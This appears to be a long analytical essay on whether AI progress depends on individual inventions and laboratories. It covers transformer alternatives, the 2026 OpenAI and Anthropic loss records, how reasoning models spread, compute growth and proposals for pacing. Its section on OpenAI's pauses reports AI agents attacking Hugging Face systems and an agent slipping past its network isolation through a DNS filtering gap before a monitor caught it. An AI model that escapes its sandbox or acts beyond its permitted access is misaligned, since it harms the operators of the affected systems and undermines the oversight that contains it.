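Branwen said in 2021 that no recurrent network could yet replace the transformer. Some strong candidates have appeared since. One is Mamba, a state-space model that Albert Gu and Tri Dao published in December 2023. It keeps a running state like a recurrent network, but updates it in the simplified way described above, so it can train in parallel. Gu and Dao reported that a Mamba model with 3 billion parameters matched transformers twice its size.

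In 2024 a team at Nvidia tested state-space models at a larger scale, training models of 8 billion parameters on up to 3.5 trillion tokens, which takes more than half as much compute as GPT-3. The pure state-space models matched or beat the transformer on many tasks but did worse when they had to copy exact details from earlier in a text, such as a number from a phone book. Their fixed-size state can't hold everything, while a transformer can look back at each token. A hybrid with attention in 7% of its layers beat the transformer on all 12 standard tests.

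A group led by Sepp Hochreiter, one of the LSTM's inventors, developed a successor called xLSTM. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) compared it with transformers in 672 training runs, using models with 80 million to 7 billion parameters. The largest run used 8.5×10²² FLOP. xLSTM reached a lower loss at every level of compute tested. Its recurrent layers need fewer operations than attention, so the same amount of compute can train a larger model, and this advantage grows with the length of the text.

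This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that recurrent networks inevitably level off. The largest run used about six times the compute at which Gundlach and colleagues estimated a 352-fold gap, yet the transformer had no advantage. Several of the researchers work for NXAI, which develops xLSTM, and they compared it with a fairly plain transformer design from 2023, so the best current transformers might do better. But even a rough tie would show that a recurrent design can make use of this much compute.

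The AI researcher François Chollet goes further. He says the choice of design can't be fundamentally important, because so many recent designs roughly match the transformer. He thinks the data matters more. A reader quoted him in an online discussion of *Were RNNs all we needed?*, a paper on another recurrent design.

All of these designs came after the transformer, though, and owe a lot to it. xLSTM alternates its recurrent layers with the same kind of feed-forward layers as a transformer, and its memory stores keys and values that it looks up with queries. Beck and colleagues trained it with AdamW and a modern web dataset, using methods that developers had refined mostly on transformers. They also knew that large language models were worth building, and they had a target to beat. Someone trying to improve the LSTM in 2018 would have had none of this.

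*State-Space Modeling in Long Sequence Processing* (2024) describes variants of attention that are recurrent networks in another form. If a designer leaves out the step that makes the attention weights add up to 1, the network can store a running total of keys and values instead of looking back at each token. Jürgen Schmidhuber had described a closely related network in 1991. So a fairly direct route led from recurrence to something like a transformer, but nobody followed it to a useful language model for 26 years, and computers were too slow for most of that time.

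The late arrival of alternatives might also make a substitute for the transformer look harder to find than it was. Mamba appeared six and a half years after the transformer and xLSTM nearly seven, but few researchers worked on recurrent networks in those years. Without the transformer, many more would have worked on them, and laboratories would have had a strong reason to test the results at scale.

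Without the transformer paper, AI progress would most likely have been delayed by about one to three years. At least two groups outside the transformer team had parallel translation networks by May 2017, self-attention was spreading, and a partial substitute would have closed much of the gap. A delay of five years or more would probably have happened only if a substitute had taken a long time to appear and investors had lost interest. That is less likely, but the scepticism the team met within Google makes it hard to rule out.

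On a panel hosted by NVIDIA, Shazeer compared recurrent networks to the steam engine and transformers to internal combustion. If the comparison is fair, progress would have been slower without the transformer but would not have stopped. If the leading models had been convolutional or recurrent instead, they would have needed less computation to process long texts from the start, but they might have been worse at recalling exact details until somebody added enough attention.

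## Whether one laboratory's choices move the frontier

Google published the transformer in 2017, but OpenAI was the first to build a very large text predictor with it. Other companies had the same design and more compute, so the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 is a good test of whether one company's decision can change when an advance happens. Another test became possible in late 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic published the pretraining loss of their models over several years.

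### OpenAI's bet on scale

OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, in February 2019. Over the next year Nvidia built a language model with 8.3 billion parameters, Google built one with 11 billion and Microsoft built one with 17 billion. In May 2020 OpenAI described GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. GPT-3 could translate, answer questions or do simple arithmetic after seeing a few examples in its prompt, without further training.

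Google and DeepMind both had enough chips to train GPT-3 but used them for other projects. In January 2020 Google described Meena, a chatbot with only 2.6 billion parameters, trained on about 10 trillion tokens, most of them repeats. At six operations per parameter per token, training Meena took about 1.6×10²³ FLOP, half as much as GPT-3. Training AlphaGo Zero three years earlier had probably taken DeepMind about as much compute as GPT-3.

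In 2020, Gwern Branwen argued that OpenAI's rivals lacked its belief in scale more than they lacked compute. He thought DeepMind expected to assemble intelligence from many separate parts, some modelled on the brain, and that Google's other AI group was too practical to spend millions on a speculative idea.

DeepMind trained Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, in November and December 2020, about six months after OpenAI described GPT-3, though it published nothing about Gopher for another year. Huawei and the South Korean company Naver announced models with about 200 billion parameters in the spring of 2021. Around the same time, several people who had worked on GPT-3 left OpenAI and founded Anthropic, bringing their belief in scaling to the new company.

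But all these companies had seen GPT-3 work. We can guess when a model of that size would have come without it by extending the earlier trend. The largest ordinary language model grew from 1.5 billion to 17 billion parameters in the year to February 2020, a factor of about 11. At that pace, somebody would have reached GPT-3's 175 billion in January 2021, eight months after OpenAI did.

An eight-month delay is probably too short an estimate. GPT-2 had started the race, so the trend already includes OpenAI's influence, and nobody else had shown much interest in a model that could do tasks from examples in a prompt. Google was mostly retraining its models for each task. One to two years seems more plausible, but a much longer delay seems unlikely because two other laboratories were already paying for training runs of similar size.

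### OpenAI's loss record

In November 2026 Pachocki published the losses of OpenAI's base models, the networks produced by pretraining, on a fixed set of the company's own code. He wanted developers to have a shared measure for safety standards, and thought this outweighed the help it gave competitors. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists some of the values. The last column converts each loss into the probability that the model typically gave the right token.

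| Base model | Loss | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| The model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the 13 models OpenAI had trained since GPT-3.5, leaving out an unreleased internal one. They place the sevenfold speed-up described earlier, from 0.022 to 0.156 a year, in February 2026. The exact ratio depends on how one fits the earlier trend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range as four to ten times.

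The difference greatly affects forecasts. Going from 0.76 to 0.69 takes about five months at the later rate and more than three years at the earlier one.

Most of the slow early decline in loss came between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, a drop of about 0.08. After that the loss hardly moved, except with GPT-4.5, a larger model from early 2025. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that GPT-5.2 scored hardly any better than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released nearly three years earlier.

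A standard scaling law predicts something quite different from either period. If effective compute grows by a factor g each year, the reducible loss after t years is:

L − E = (L₀ − E) × g^(−αt)

L₀ is the loss at the start. The reducible part of the loss therefore shrinks by the same fraction every year, so the yearly drop gets smaller. With the values used earlier, α = 0.093 and g = 12.3, it shrinks by 21% a year. A loss that started 0.50 above the floor would fall by about 0.10 in the first year, 0.08 in the second and 0.07 in the third. OpenAI's loss instead fell slowly at first and then quickly.

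The same formula can be rearranged to calculate how fast effective compute must have grown to produce each slope. The result depends on the floor for OpenAI's code, which is not public, so the table gives results for three possible values. The calculations use a typical loss of 0.9 before the break and 0.8 after it.

| Assumed floor | Implied growth before February 2026 | Implied growth after |
|---|---|---|
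| 0 | 1.3 times a year | 8 times a year |
| 0.2 | 1.4 times a year | 16 times a year |
| 0.4 | 1.6 times a year | 66 times a year |

These figures are rough because the exponent comes from small transformers trained on web text, but the implied growth before 2026 is far below 12.3 times a year in every row. The later growth is ordinary or extraordinary depending on the floor. The slow years before 2026 therefore need explaining at least as much as the fast one.

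### Why the loss fell faster in 2026

In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user gw thinks OpenAI was mostly catching up. Many people believe the company failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model codenamed Spud, which appeared around March 2026, as the result of two years of research coming together at once. In gw's account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied the improvements it had stored up, and then did several larger training runs in quick succession on compute it already had. The timing fits, since Spud and GPT-6.2 were about five or six months apart and outsiders usually estimate that the largest runs take three or four months. gw doesn't claim that this is definitely true, but calls it the null hypothesis, meaning the default explanation unless the evidence favors another.

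Some of the flat stretch may also have been OpenAI's choice. A developer that expects to run a model billions of times can train a small network on far more text than would give the lowest loss for the same training compute. Patel and Han (2026) estimate in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* that frontier models are overtrained on up to 100 times the usual amount of text. The smaller network saves compute in deployment and in reinforcement learning, where the model has to generate huge numbers of attempts.

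OpenAI's prices fit this. It charged $30 per million input tokens for GPT-4 in March 2023 and $5 for GPT-4o in May 2024. The company was getting about the same loss from a much cheaper model. A plot of loss over time cannot show this software progress. In early 2025 OpenAI also sold access to GPT-4.5, which reached a lower loss, but it charged $75 per million input tokens and withdrew the model from its developer service within five months.

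A jump in training compute could also explain the 2026 models' lower loss. OpenAI's chart has no axis for compute, and Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, wished it did. Compute would explain the improvement if the 2026 models lay further along the same curve as the earlier ones, while better methods or data would explain it if they lay below that curve. OpenAI's total spending on compute has been growing about threefold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, which gives little sign of a sudden change. But the share that goes into one pretraining run can jump while total spending grows smoothly.

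Research may also have sped up, because AI systems now do much of it. The best evidence is METR's November 2026 report, based on Anthropic's confidential data, that progress at the company had become about twice as fast. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, notes that METR guessed AI had caused most of the speedup, and that growth in training compute had not sped up.

Doubling research speed would not be enough to explain OpenAI's curve. Suppose software progress rose from threefold a year to ninefold, which is twice as fast on a logarithmic scale, while compute kept growing 4.1-fold a year. Effective compute would then grow about 37-fold a year instead of 12.3-fold, and the loss would fall 1.4 times as fast. For the change to be sevenfold, something must have been holding the earlier models back.

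It is also unclear how much AI contributed to Anthropic's progress. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph for different groups of models. The scores fit quite well with a single jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, a family of larger models, followed by progress about 1.6 times as fast as before. Two of the 11 researchers METR quoted mentioned hiring, and one of them considered it the biggest factor. METR thought something other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025, but Anthropic had the details removed.

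The shape of OpenAI's curve could also be an artefact of measurement, a concern raised by Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who writes about AI scaling. The blog Don't Worry About the Vase doubts this, but concedes that the set of held-out code is small.

Part of the pattern may be an artefact of the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, which OpenAI changed with GPT-4o in 2024. If the new tokenizer used 5% fewer tokens for the same code, a model of unchanged ability would have the same total loss spread over fewer tokens, so its loss per token would rise from 0.91 to 0.96. Unless OpenAI corrected for this, the rise would hide about two years of improvement at the earlier rate. The change could make the flat years look flatter than they were, but it could not produce a fall two years later.

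A change in training data could move the frontier. Raschka lists the share of code in the data among the dull choices that improve pretraining. If a developer adds more code, its models will predict code better but may not predict anything else better.

Recovery explains most of the change better than the alternatives, provided it includes the choice to build cheap models as well as the failed runs. It accounts for the slow years without assuming that anyone suddenly got better at research. If recovery is the right explanation, the fall in loss should slow down once OpenAI has used up its stored improvements and spare compute, probably during 2027. If AI is speeding up research, the loss should keep falling at the new rate or faster.

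### Anthropic's curve

Kaplan published Anthropic's loss record on 4 December 2026. Its shape can be compared with that of OpenAI's record, but its levels cannot, because the companies used different text. According to Techkoll, METR found that Anthropic's loss had also fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. This may be partly because OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026, while Anthropic's kept falling.

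This is what one would expect if OpenAI had a problem of its own and the whole industry also sped up somewhat. It also counts against the idea that the frontier depends on any one company, because the leading developer's pretraining barely improved for almost three years while a rival's kept improving.

OpenAI's recovery is hardly visible in general measures of capability. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single score, shows no change of trend in early 2026, and neither does a similar index from METR. Three METR researchers suggested a possible explanation the day after Kaplan's post. Models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, such as a long chain of reasoning before the answer, and getting better at this can raise benchmark scores while loss stays the same. OpenAI's models may have improved mostly in this way before 2026 and more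 through pretraining since.

### What loss leaves out

OpenAI has improved its models' capability with little change in pretraining loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) cites two models from Anthropic's comparison, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than either and scored 137. The extra pretraining in GPT-4.5 therefore added 10 points over GPT-4o, and the extra reinforcement learning behind o3 added about 22.

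OpenAI calls o3 a reasoning model. AI Futures Project's *Making sense of OpenAI's models* explains that the company made such models by giving its existing base models further training, so similar losses are no surprise. The recipe, as DeepSeek later described its own version, works roughly like this:

1. Start with a pretrained model and a large set of problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and coding problems.
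2. Have the model attempt each problem several times, writing out its reasoning before each answer.
3. Give an attempt a score of 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
4. Compare each score with the average for that problem and divide by the spread (the standard deviation). If two of eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25 and the spread is 0.43, so each success gets (1 − 0.25)/0.43, or about +1.7, and each failure gets about −0.6.
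5. Adjust the parameters to make the tokens in attempts with positive values more likely and those in the others less likely, then repeat.

A model can learn to reason without being shown how. Over many rounds of training, DeepSeek's model learned to write longer answers, check its work and start again when an approach failed. This training alone raised its accuracy on problems from a US mathematics competition from 16% to 71%.

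The effect on the frontier was large. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared how well several curves fit four measures of capability. On three, the best fit was one straight line for ordinary models and another for reasoning models. The second line started higher and rose two to three times as fast. These three measures focus heavily on mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check. The fourth, a set of unusual machine learning tasks that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

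The dates fit less well. Epoch AI dates the change in the best capability score to April 2024, five months before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, but the change in METR's measure of task length came in October, a month after that release. With so few models to fit, the dates are likely to be off by some months.

An estimate for models with downloadable weights supports the same conclusion. Among models with the same perplexity, capability has risen 52% as fast as it has for the best open models overall. If so, about half of the best open models' progress came from something that pretraining loss does not measure. That is a problem for proposals to limit AI development by capping loss. It is a bigger problem for the simple version of the compute view, in which more training compute lowers loss and lower loss increases capability.

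That other route still uses compute. Reinforcement learning needs many attempts, and a reasoning model does far more computation on each answer. OpenAI's choice introduced a new way to turn computation into capability, much as the transformer had.

### How fast reasoning models spread

OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. Others followed quickly.

| Developer | First reasoning model | Months after o1-preview |
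|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | R1-Lite-Preview, November 2024 | 2 |
| Alibaba | QwQ-32B-Preview, November 2024 | 3 |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, December 2024 | 3 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | 5 |

DeepSeek released the full version of R1 in January 2025, along with its weights and a description of the method. R1 scored 79.8% on the same mathematics competition, compared with 79.2% for the full version of o1.

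The few months in the table measure how long a lead lasts, but they are weak evidence that the world would have had reasoning models by early 2025 without OpenAI. The other companies were copying a result, even if they had to work out the method themselves. OpenAI hid the model's full reasoning and gave few details of the training, but it published a chart on which accuracy rose steadily as the company used more compute for reinforcement learning, and again as the model used more on each answer. From that chart, a rival could learn that the approach works, that it keeps working with more compute, and roughly where to look. Without it, a researcher would have to choose among dozens of ideas and persuade a manager to fund one.

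Work published before September 2024 is better evidence on that. In 2022 researchers at Stanford and Google trained a model on its own written reasoning when that reasoning led to the right answer. In February 2024 DeepSeek described the scoring method from step 4 and used it for reinforcement learning on mathematics. In July 2024 a DeepMind system trained by reinforcement learning wrote computer-checkable proofs that helped earn a silver-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A month later researchers at Berkeley and DeepMind found that extra computation at answer time could, on some problems, let a model beat one 14 times as large.

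So at least two other organisations had most of the pieces. They were not entirely independent of OpenAI, since Reuters had reported in November 2023 that it had a promising secret project on mathematics. Even so, somebody would probably have combined the pieces within about a year.

A company could also have a reasoning model without getting the full benefit. In late 2026, the blogger nostalgebraist looked at each company's ECI scores separately (*nostalgebraist's Shortform*). Progress at the frontier became about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024 because OpenAI sped up and overtook everyone else. Anthropic's progress sped up by about the same amount, but not until late 2025. Anthropic had been improving slightly faster than OpenAI before either company sped up, so it was slightly faster again afterwards, and it caught up and took the lead.

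nostalgebraist therefore asks why Anthropic's acceleration should need a new explanation, such as AI systems doing the research. It could be the gain from large-scale reinforcement learning, arriving a year or more later than at OpenAI. If each company doubled its speed once, the frontier has not doubled twice. The data are sparse, and METR had access to internal evidence that nostalgebraist lacked. But the pattern is a warning against reading a change in one company's method as a change in the pace of the whole field.

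### Leading with smaller training runs

Anthropic reached the frontier without training the largest models. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who co-wrote the 2020 scaling law paper, reportedly said in December 2026 that most of that year's Claude models had taken less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. That is under a fifth of the estimate for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. At the growth rates used earlier, a fivefold advantage in compute should give a lead of about eight months.

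If the figure is right, the size of a company's training runs is a poor guide to its rank, and the largest run doesn't always produce the best model. Methods, data and the amount of reinforcement learning easily outweighed a fivefold difference in size.

A company can lead with modest final training runs and still depend on an enormous amount of compute to find out what to put in them, so its lead is less of a problem for a broader version of the compute view that also counts experiments. If an H100 chip rents for $2 an hour and runs at 40% of its maximum speed, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $140 million. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's computing bill for July to September 2026 at almost $10 billion, so one such run would be about 1.4% of that quarter's spending. Most of the rest goes on serving customers, experiments and other training. Anthropic's spending has also been growing about fourfold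 a year, faster than OpenAI's.

### Rank and date

A laboratory's choices change its own rank. OpenAI began as a small organisation with borrowed computers and became the leading developer of language models by betting on scale. It regained a clear lead in 2024 by betting on reasoning, and Anthropic then overtook it. If the number of chips determined rank, Google would have led throughout.

The effect on the frontier's date is smaller, and nostalgebraist's account allows a rough calculation. If OpenAI had never developed reasoning models and the frontier had sped up only when Anthropic did, about 15 months later, the frontier would have moved at half the speed for those 15 months. It would have fallen seven and a half months behind, measured at the new pace. Google or DeepSeek might have shortened the delay by speeding up before Anthropic. But Anthropic had OpenAI's example to follow and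 might have taken longer without it. If the speed-up had come 30 months late, the delay would have been 15 months.

The delay was perhaps one to two years for GPT-3 and perhaps six to twelve months for reasoning models. It was shorter for reasoning models partly because more companies had the money and staff to try the idea by 2024. The same competition limits the damage from mistakes. OpenAI lost a large part of its lead because its pretraining stalled, but customers could buy a better model from another company.

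A laboratory's choice can have a longer-lasting effect if it changes how much everyone invests. GPT-3 led to ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, and spending on AI chips then rose steeply. If the boom had started a year later, every laboratory would have had less compute for both experiments and training, and no rival could have made up the difference by copying a method.

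## Whether the supply of compute is itself a choice

The compute view holds only if capability is closely linked to compute and compute keeps growing whatever companies, investors and governments decide.

### The investment loop

Compute grows through a loop:

1. A developer trains a model that can do more than the last one.
2. Customers pay to use it, and investors raise their estimates of what later models will earn.
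3. The developer spends the money on chips, electricity and buildings, often ordering them years ahead.
4. The new hardware runs more experiments and larger training runs, which lead to the next model.

Beliefs matter most in step 2, because investors pay for hardware before anyone knows how much the resulting models will earn. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was advertising a potential market of $30 trillion, about a quarter of what the world produces in a year, as it prepared to sell shares to the public. An investor who expects the company to capture a tenth of that market will pay for a great deal of compute. Karpf thinks nothing about AI's future is inevitable, because regulations help determine which uses of a technology make money.

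Governments can intervene in steps 3 and 4. They can refuse permission for a data centre, restrict chip sales, or limit what developers train on the chips they have.

Developers also choose how to use their compute. GPT-5, released in 2025, took less compute to train than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI points out that companies had been scaling up post-training for reasoning much faster than pretraining. It expected the dip to be temporary, since tripling post-training compute would soon mean almost tripling total training compute. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* also gives a physical reason, that even the richest companies need time to build data centres.

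Hardware was still scarce in September 2026. Heavy use of OpenAI's Astra model led the company to pause new subscriptions to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026).

### When growth has to slow

Training compute for the leading language models has been growing about fivefold a year, and total spending on compute about threefold at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic. Anthropic spends about $40 billion a year. If that kept growing fourfold a year, it would reach $2.6 trillion in 2029 and $41 trillion in 2031, about a third of the world's current annual output. These growth rates have to slow before then, unless AI makes the world economy much larger.

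Electricity may become a limit at about the same time. Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute estimated in 2025 that the largest training runs would need 4 to 16 gigawatts by 2030, while a large nuclear reactor supplies about one.

How much a slowdown in spending would delay advanced AI depends on software progress. Suppose spending levelled off and compute grew only about 1.3-fold a year, as chips got cheaper. If software still improved threefold a year, effective compute would grow 3.9-fold a year instead of 12.3-fold, and what is now a year's progress would take 1.8 years. If software slowed in the same proportion as compute, because researchers had too little compute for experiments, the same progress would take 5.4 years.

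Whitfill, Snodin and Becker make the second assumption in their 2025 study of compute slowdowns. They used OpenAI's projection of its compute, which grows more slowly in later years. In their model, AI that completes month-long tasks with 80% reliability arrives seven years later than the past trend suggests. The model excludes the possibility that AI systems take over research and speed it up without more chips. If that happens, seven years is probably too long. Even so, advanced AI could arrive much later if money runs short first.

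### Can people hold back a technology they want?

So far these limits come from cost and construction. People could also decide to slow down, but Barnett and colleagues argue that restraint fails when a technology has no good substitute and quickly brings a large advantage. They apply this to four cases:

- **Nuclear power.** Countries can regulate it heavily because coal, oil, gas and dams also supply energy at a similar price.
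- **Nuclear weapons.** No conventional weapon is nearly as powerful, so many countries built them despite efforts to stop their spread.
- **Encryption.** In the 1990s the US government treated strong encryption as a munition and promoted a chip that would let officials read messages. The effort collapsed within five years as encryption software spread over the internet.
- **Human cloning.** They accept that the world has held this back. But they think cloning would take decades or centuries to bring a competitive advantage, and it has been feasible for only about a generation.

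Even if people can only delay AI, the delay could be long. If governments held AI back for as long as they have held back cloning, AI would arrive decades later.

The history of nuclear weapons also offers more evidence that restraint is possible than their account suggests. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb in the 1970s, but only nine have it today. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them. The world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to about 12,000. Countries showed this restraint even though nuclear weapons have no substitute. Restraint was easier because bomb material is hard to make and inspectors can look for the plants that make it.

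Encryption was much harder to control because anyone could copy it. AI resembles both. People can copy a trained model like any other software, but training a leading one takes huge numbers of chips, and one company in Taiwan makes nearly all the most advanced chips. A government therefore has a better chance of limiting compute than of limiting a published method.

Economic pressure does not always overcome restrictions quickly, either. China kept silk-making from spreading west for centuries, although silk was extremely valuable and had no close substitute. Smugglers did not bring silkworm eggs to the Byzantine Empire until the sixth century.

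Katja Grace collected more recent cases in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). For example, US regulators blocked human trials of vaccines against group A streptococcus from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium kills about half a million people a year. This case shows that people can forgo a large benefit for decades. But no country would have gained power over its rivals from the vaccine, so the case does not test Barnett and colleagues' claim about competition.

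The AI researcher Jan Kulveit objects that the argument for inevitability takes humanity's ability to act together as fixed. He agrees that humanity is poorly coordinated now, but he thinks it is becoming more able to act deliberately, and that a civilisation with this ability could choose which technologies to develop. He describes a race between people who build tools for coordination and people who build AI that makes human labour worthless. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, similarly treats the ability to restrain AI development as one requirement for safety.

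If Kulveit is right, past failures are weaker evidence about AI. The monarchs who tried to censor the printing press had no inspectors or treaties. But his argument depends on coordination improving before advanced AI arrives, and the signs in 2026 were mixed. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support international tools for controlling the pace of AI development. In September, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to share information on AI dangers. Trump then said the United States would not be "putting on brakes" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

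### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI first slowed its own training in August. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, dated 18 August, gave two reasons. The company's AI agents had attacked systems at the start-up Hugging Face, and early tests suggested that Astra might reach the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that OpenAI was also moving resources to safety. Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* described a two-week pause covering some reinforcement learning. On 1 September, two weeks after the first announcement, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached the Critical level and set out stronger safeguards for its release. The pause itself therefore delayed OpenAI by two weeks at most.

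A second pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. According to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper 北京商报, an agent that was supposed to have no internet access used a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that turns web names into addresses, to reach a public chatbot. A monitor raised the alarm within 15 minutes. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its newest models but kept its products running. It also decided to abandon the affected training run and start a new one, so it lost 11 days plus some of the time already spent on that run.

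On 28 September OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished model it had planned to release in October. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reported that the model had become more persistent at completing tasks, but the company had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in mid-November, so customers waited roughly two to six weeks longer for a better OpenAI model. This wait overlaps with the September pause, so adding the two delays together would count some of the time twice.

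These decisions delayed one company by weeks and the frontier by too little to measure. Anthropic kept training, and 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) describes three of its unreleased models from August, September and November, the last much more capable than anything the company had released. Anthropic did slow down a little after similar incidents of its own. 北京商报 reports that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work and paused non-essential training.

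The pauses show that a leading company can stop training in the middle of a race. They also fit the argument that a company that stops alone affects its own rank more than when advanced AI arrives. Siddiqui reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, talked to staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rivals. A coordinated pause would be a better test of whether companies can delay advanced AI.

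### Proposals for shared limits

Many people in the industry now favour pacing, but Leicht complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026) that nobody has agreed what it means or how to enforce it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed starting with outside evaluators in each company, then setting limits agreed among democratic countries, and finally coordinating with China.

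Pachocki made a more specific proposal when he published OpenAI's loss record in November. Developers would agree on a limit based on loss and other measurements. They would not cross it until they had reached a stated safety milestone, such as a successor to today's methods of monitoring a model's written reasoning. Then they would set the next limit.

An advantage of limiting loss rather than training compute is that a limit on loss would also cover gains from more efficient training. A commentator quoted by Don't Worry About the Vase points out that much of the recent acceleration seems to come from these gains.

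Kaplan welcomed the idea but said that loss had three drawbacks as a basis for a limit. The Chinese report 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) describes them:

- Because loss misses progress from reinforcement learning, a limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.
- Developers could change how they train a model so that its loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable.
- Companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions.

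He would also track a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

Loss per token is also hard to compare between companies. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, notes that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's, which lowers the loss per token. With 30% more tokens, a loss of 0.76 would become 0.58. Measuring loss per character on a shared dataset would fix this.

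Cheating is harder to prevent. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a very capable model that gives zero probability to any token containing the letter Z, so its loss on ordinary text is infinite. Auditors would catch this trick, but they might miss subtler ones. Larsen and colleagues also worry that companies would keep finding better methods while the limit held, so capability could jump if the limit ended or somebody stole the methods. They still support the proposal, because a delay followed by some catching up may be better than no delay.

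The proposal has had no measurable effect yet, but past data gives a rough idea of the effect it could have. If falling pretraining loss accounts for about half of progress at the leading companies, as it seems to for open models, stopping that fall for a year would delay capability by about six months. The delay would be shorter if companies moved their effort to reinforcement learning, and some of it would disappear once the limit ended.

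### Waiting periods and research caps

Other proposals would limit the use of AI systems to build their successors. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable" but suggests a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much more capable new model to improve future ones. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version and delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

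*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) instead proposes a 15% cap on the share of compute that companies use to make models more capable, with auditors checking how the compute is used. Companies could use the rest to serve customers or do safety research. The AI Futures Project, where Larsen and Dean both work, has modelled all these measures. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives the estimates for waiting periods and the pretraining delay.

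| Measure | Status | Modelled delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Adopted by Anthropic | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day waiting period | Adopted by Anthropic as an experiment | 2 weeks to full automation of AI research, 4 weeks to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| 60–90-day waiting period | Proposed as law | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months to the same milestones |
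| 15% cap on compute for improving models | Proposed, from January 2027 | About a year to an intelligence explosion |

The estimates for waiting periods are medians of very wide ranges. They also assume the rule applies to every small improvement for as long as AI is speeding up its own development, so a looser rule would achieve less. The six-week delay has little effect because research continues in the meantime.

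The estimated one-year delay from the research cap is plausible. In Larsen and Dean's example, a company starts with 64% of its compute going to capabilities research. Cutting that to 15% is a 4.3-fold reduction, which amounts to a delay of about seven months under the delay formula. Fewer experiments would also slow software progress and add to the delay.

Investors do not seem to have minded Anthropic's commitments. Parekh, citing Reuters, says its shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news. Investors have little reason to worry about a delay of days or weeks, so the rise doesn't show how they would react to a delay of a year.

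A common objection is that China would keep going. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, because Chinese developers would have weaker American models to distil and fewer methods to steal. That would reduce the disadvantage to the US of acting alone but not remove it, since Chinese companies also do their own research.

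### Chip rules and data-centre votes

The US government already limits China's compute directly. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*. Chinese laboratories had been using Nvidia chips in overseas data centres.

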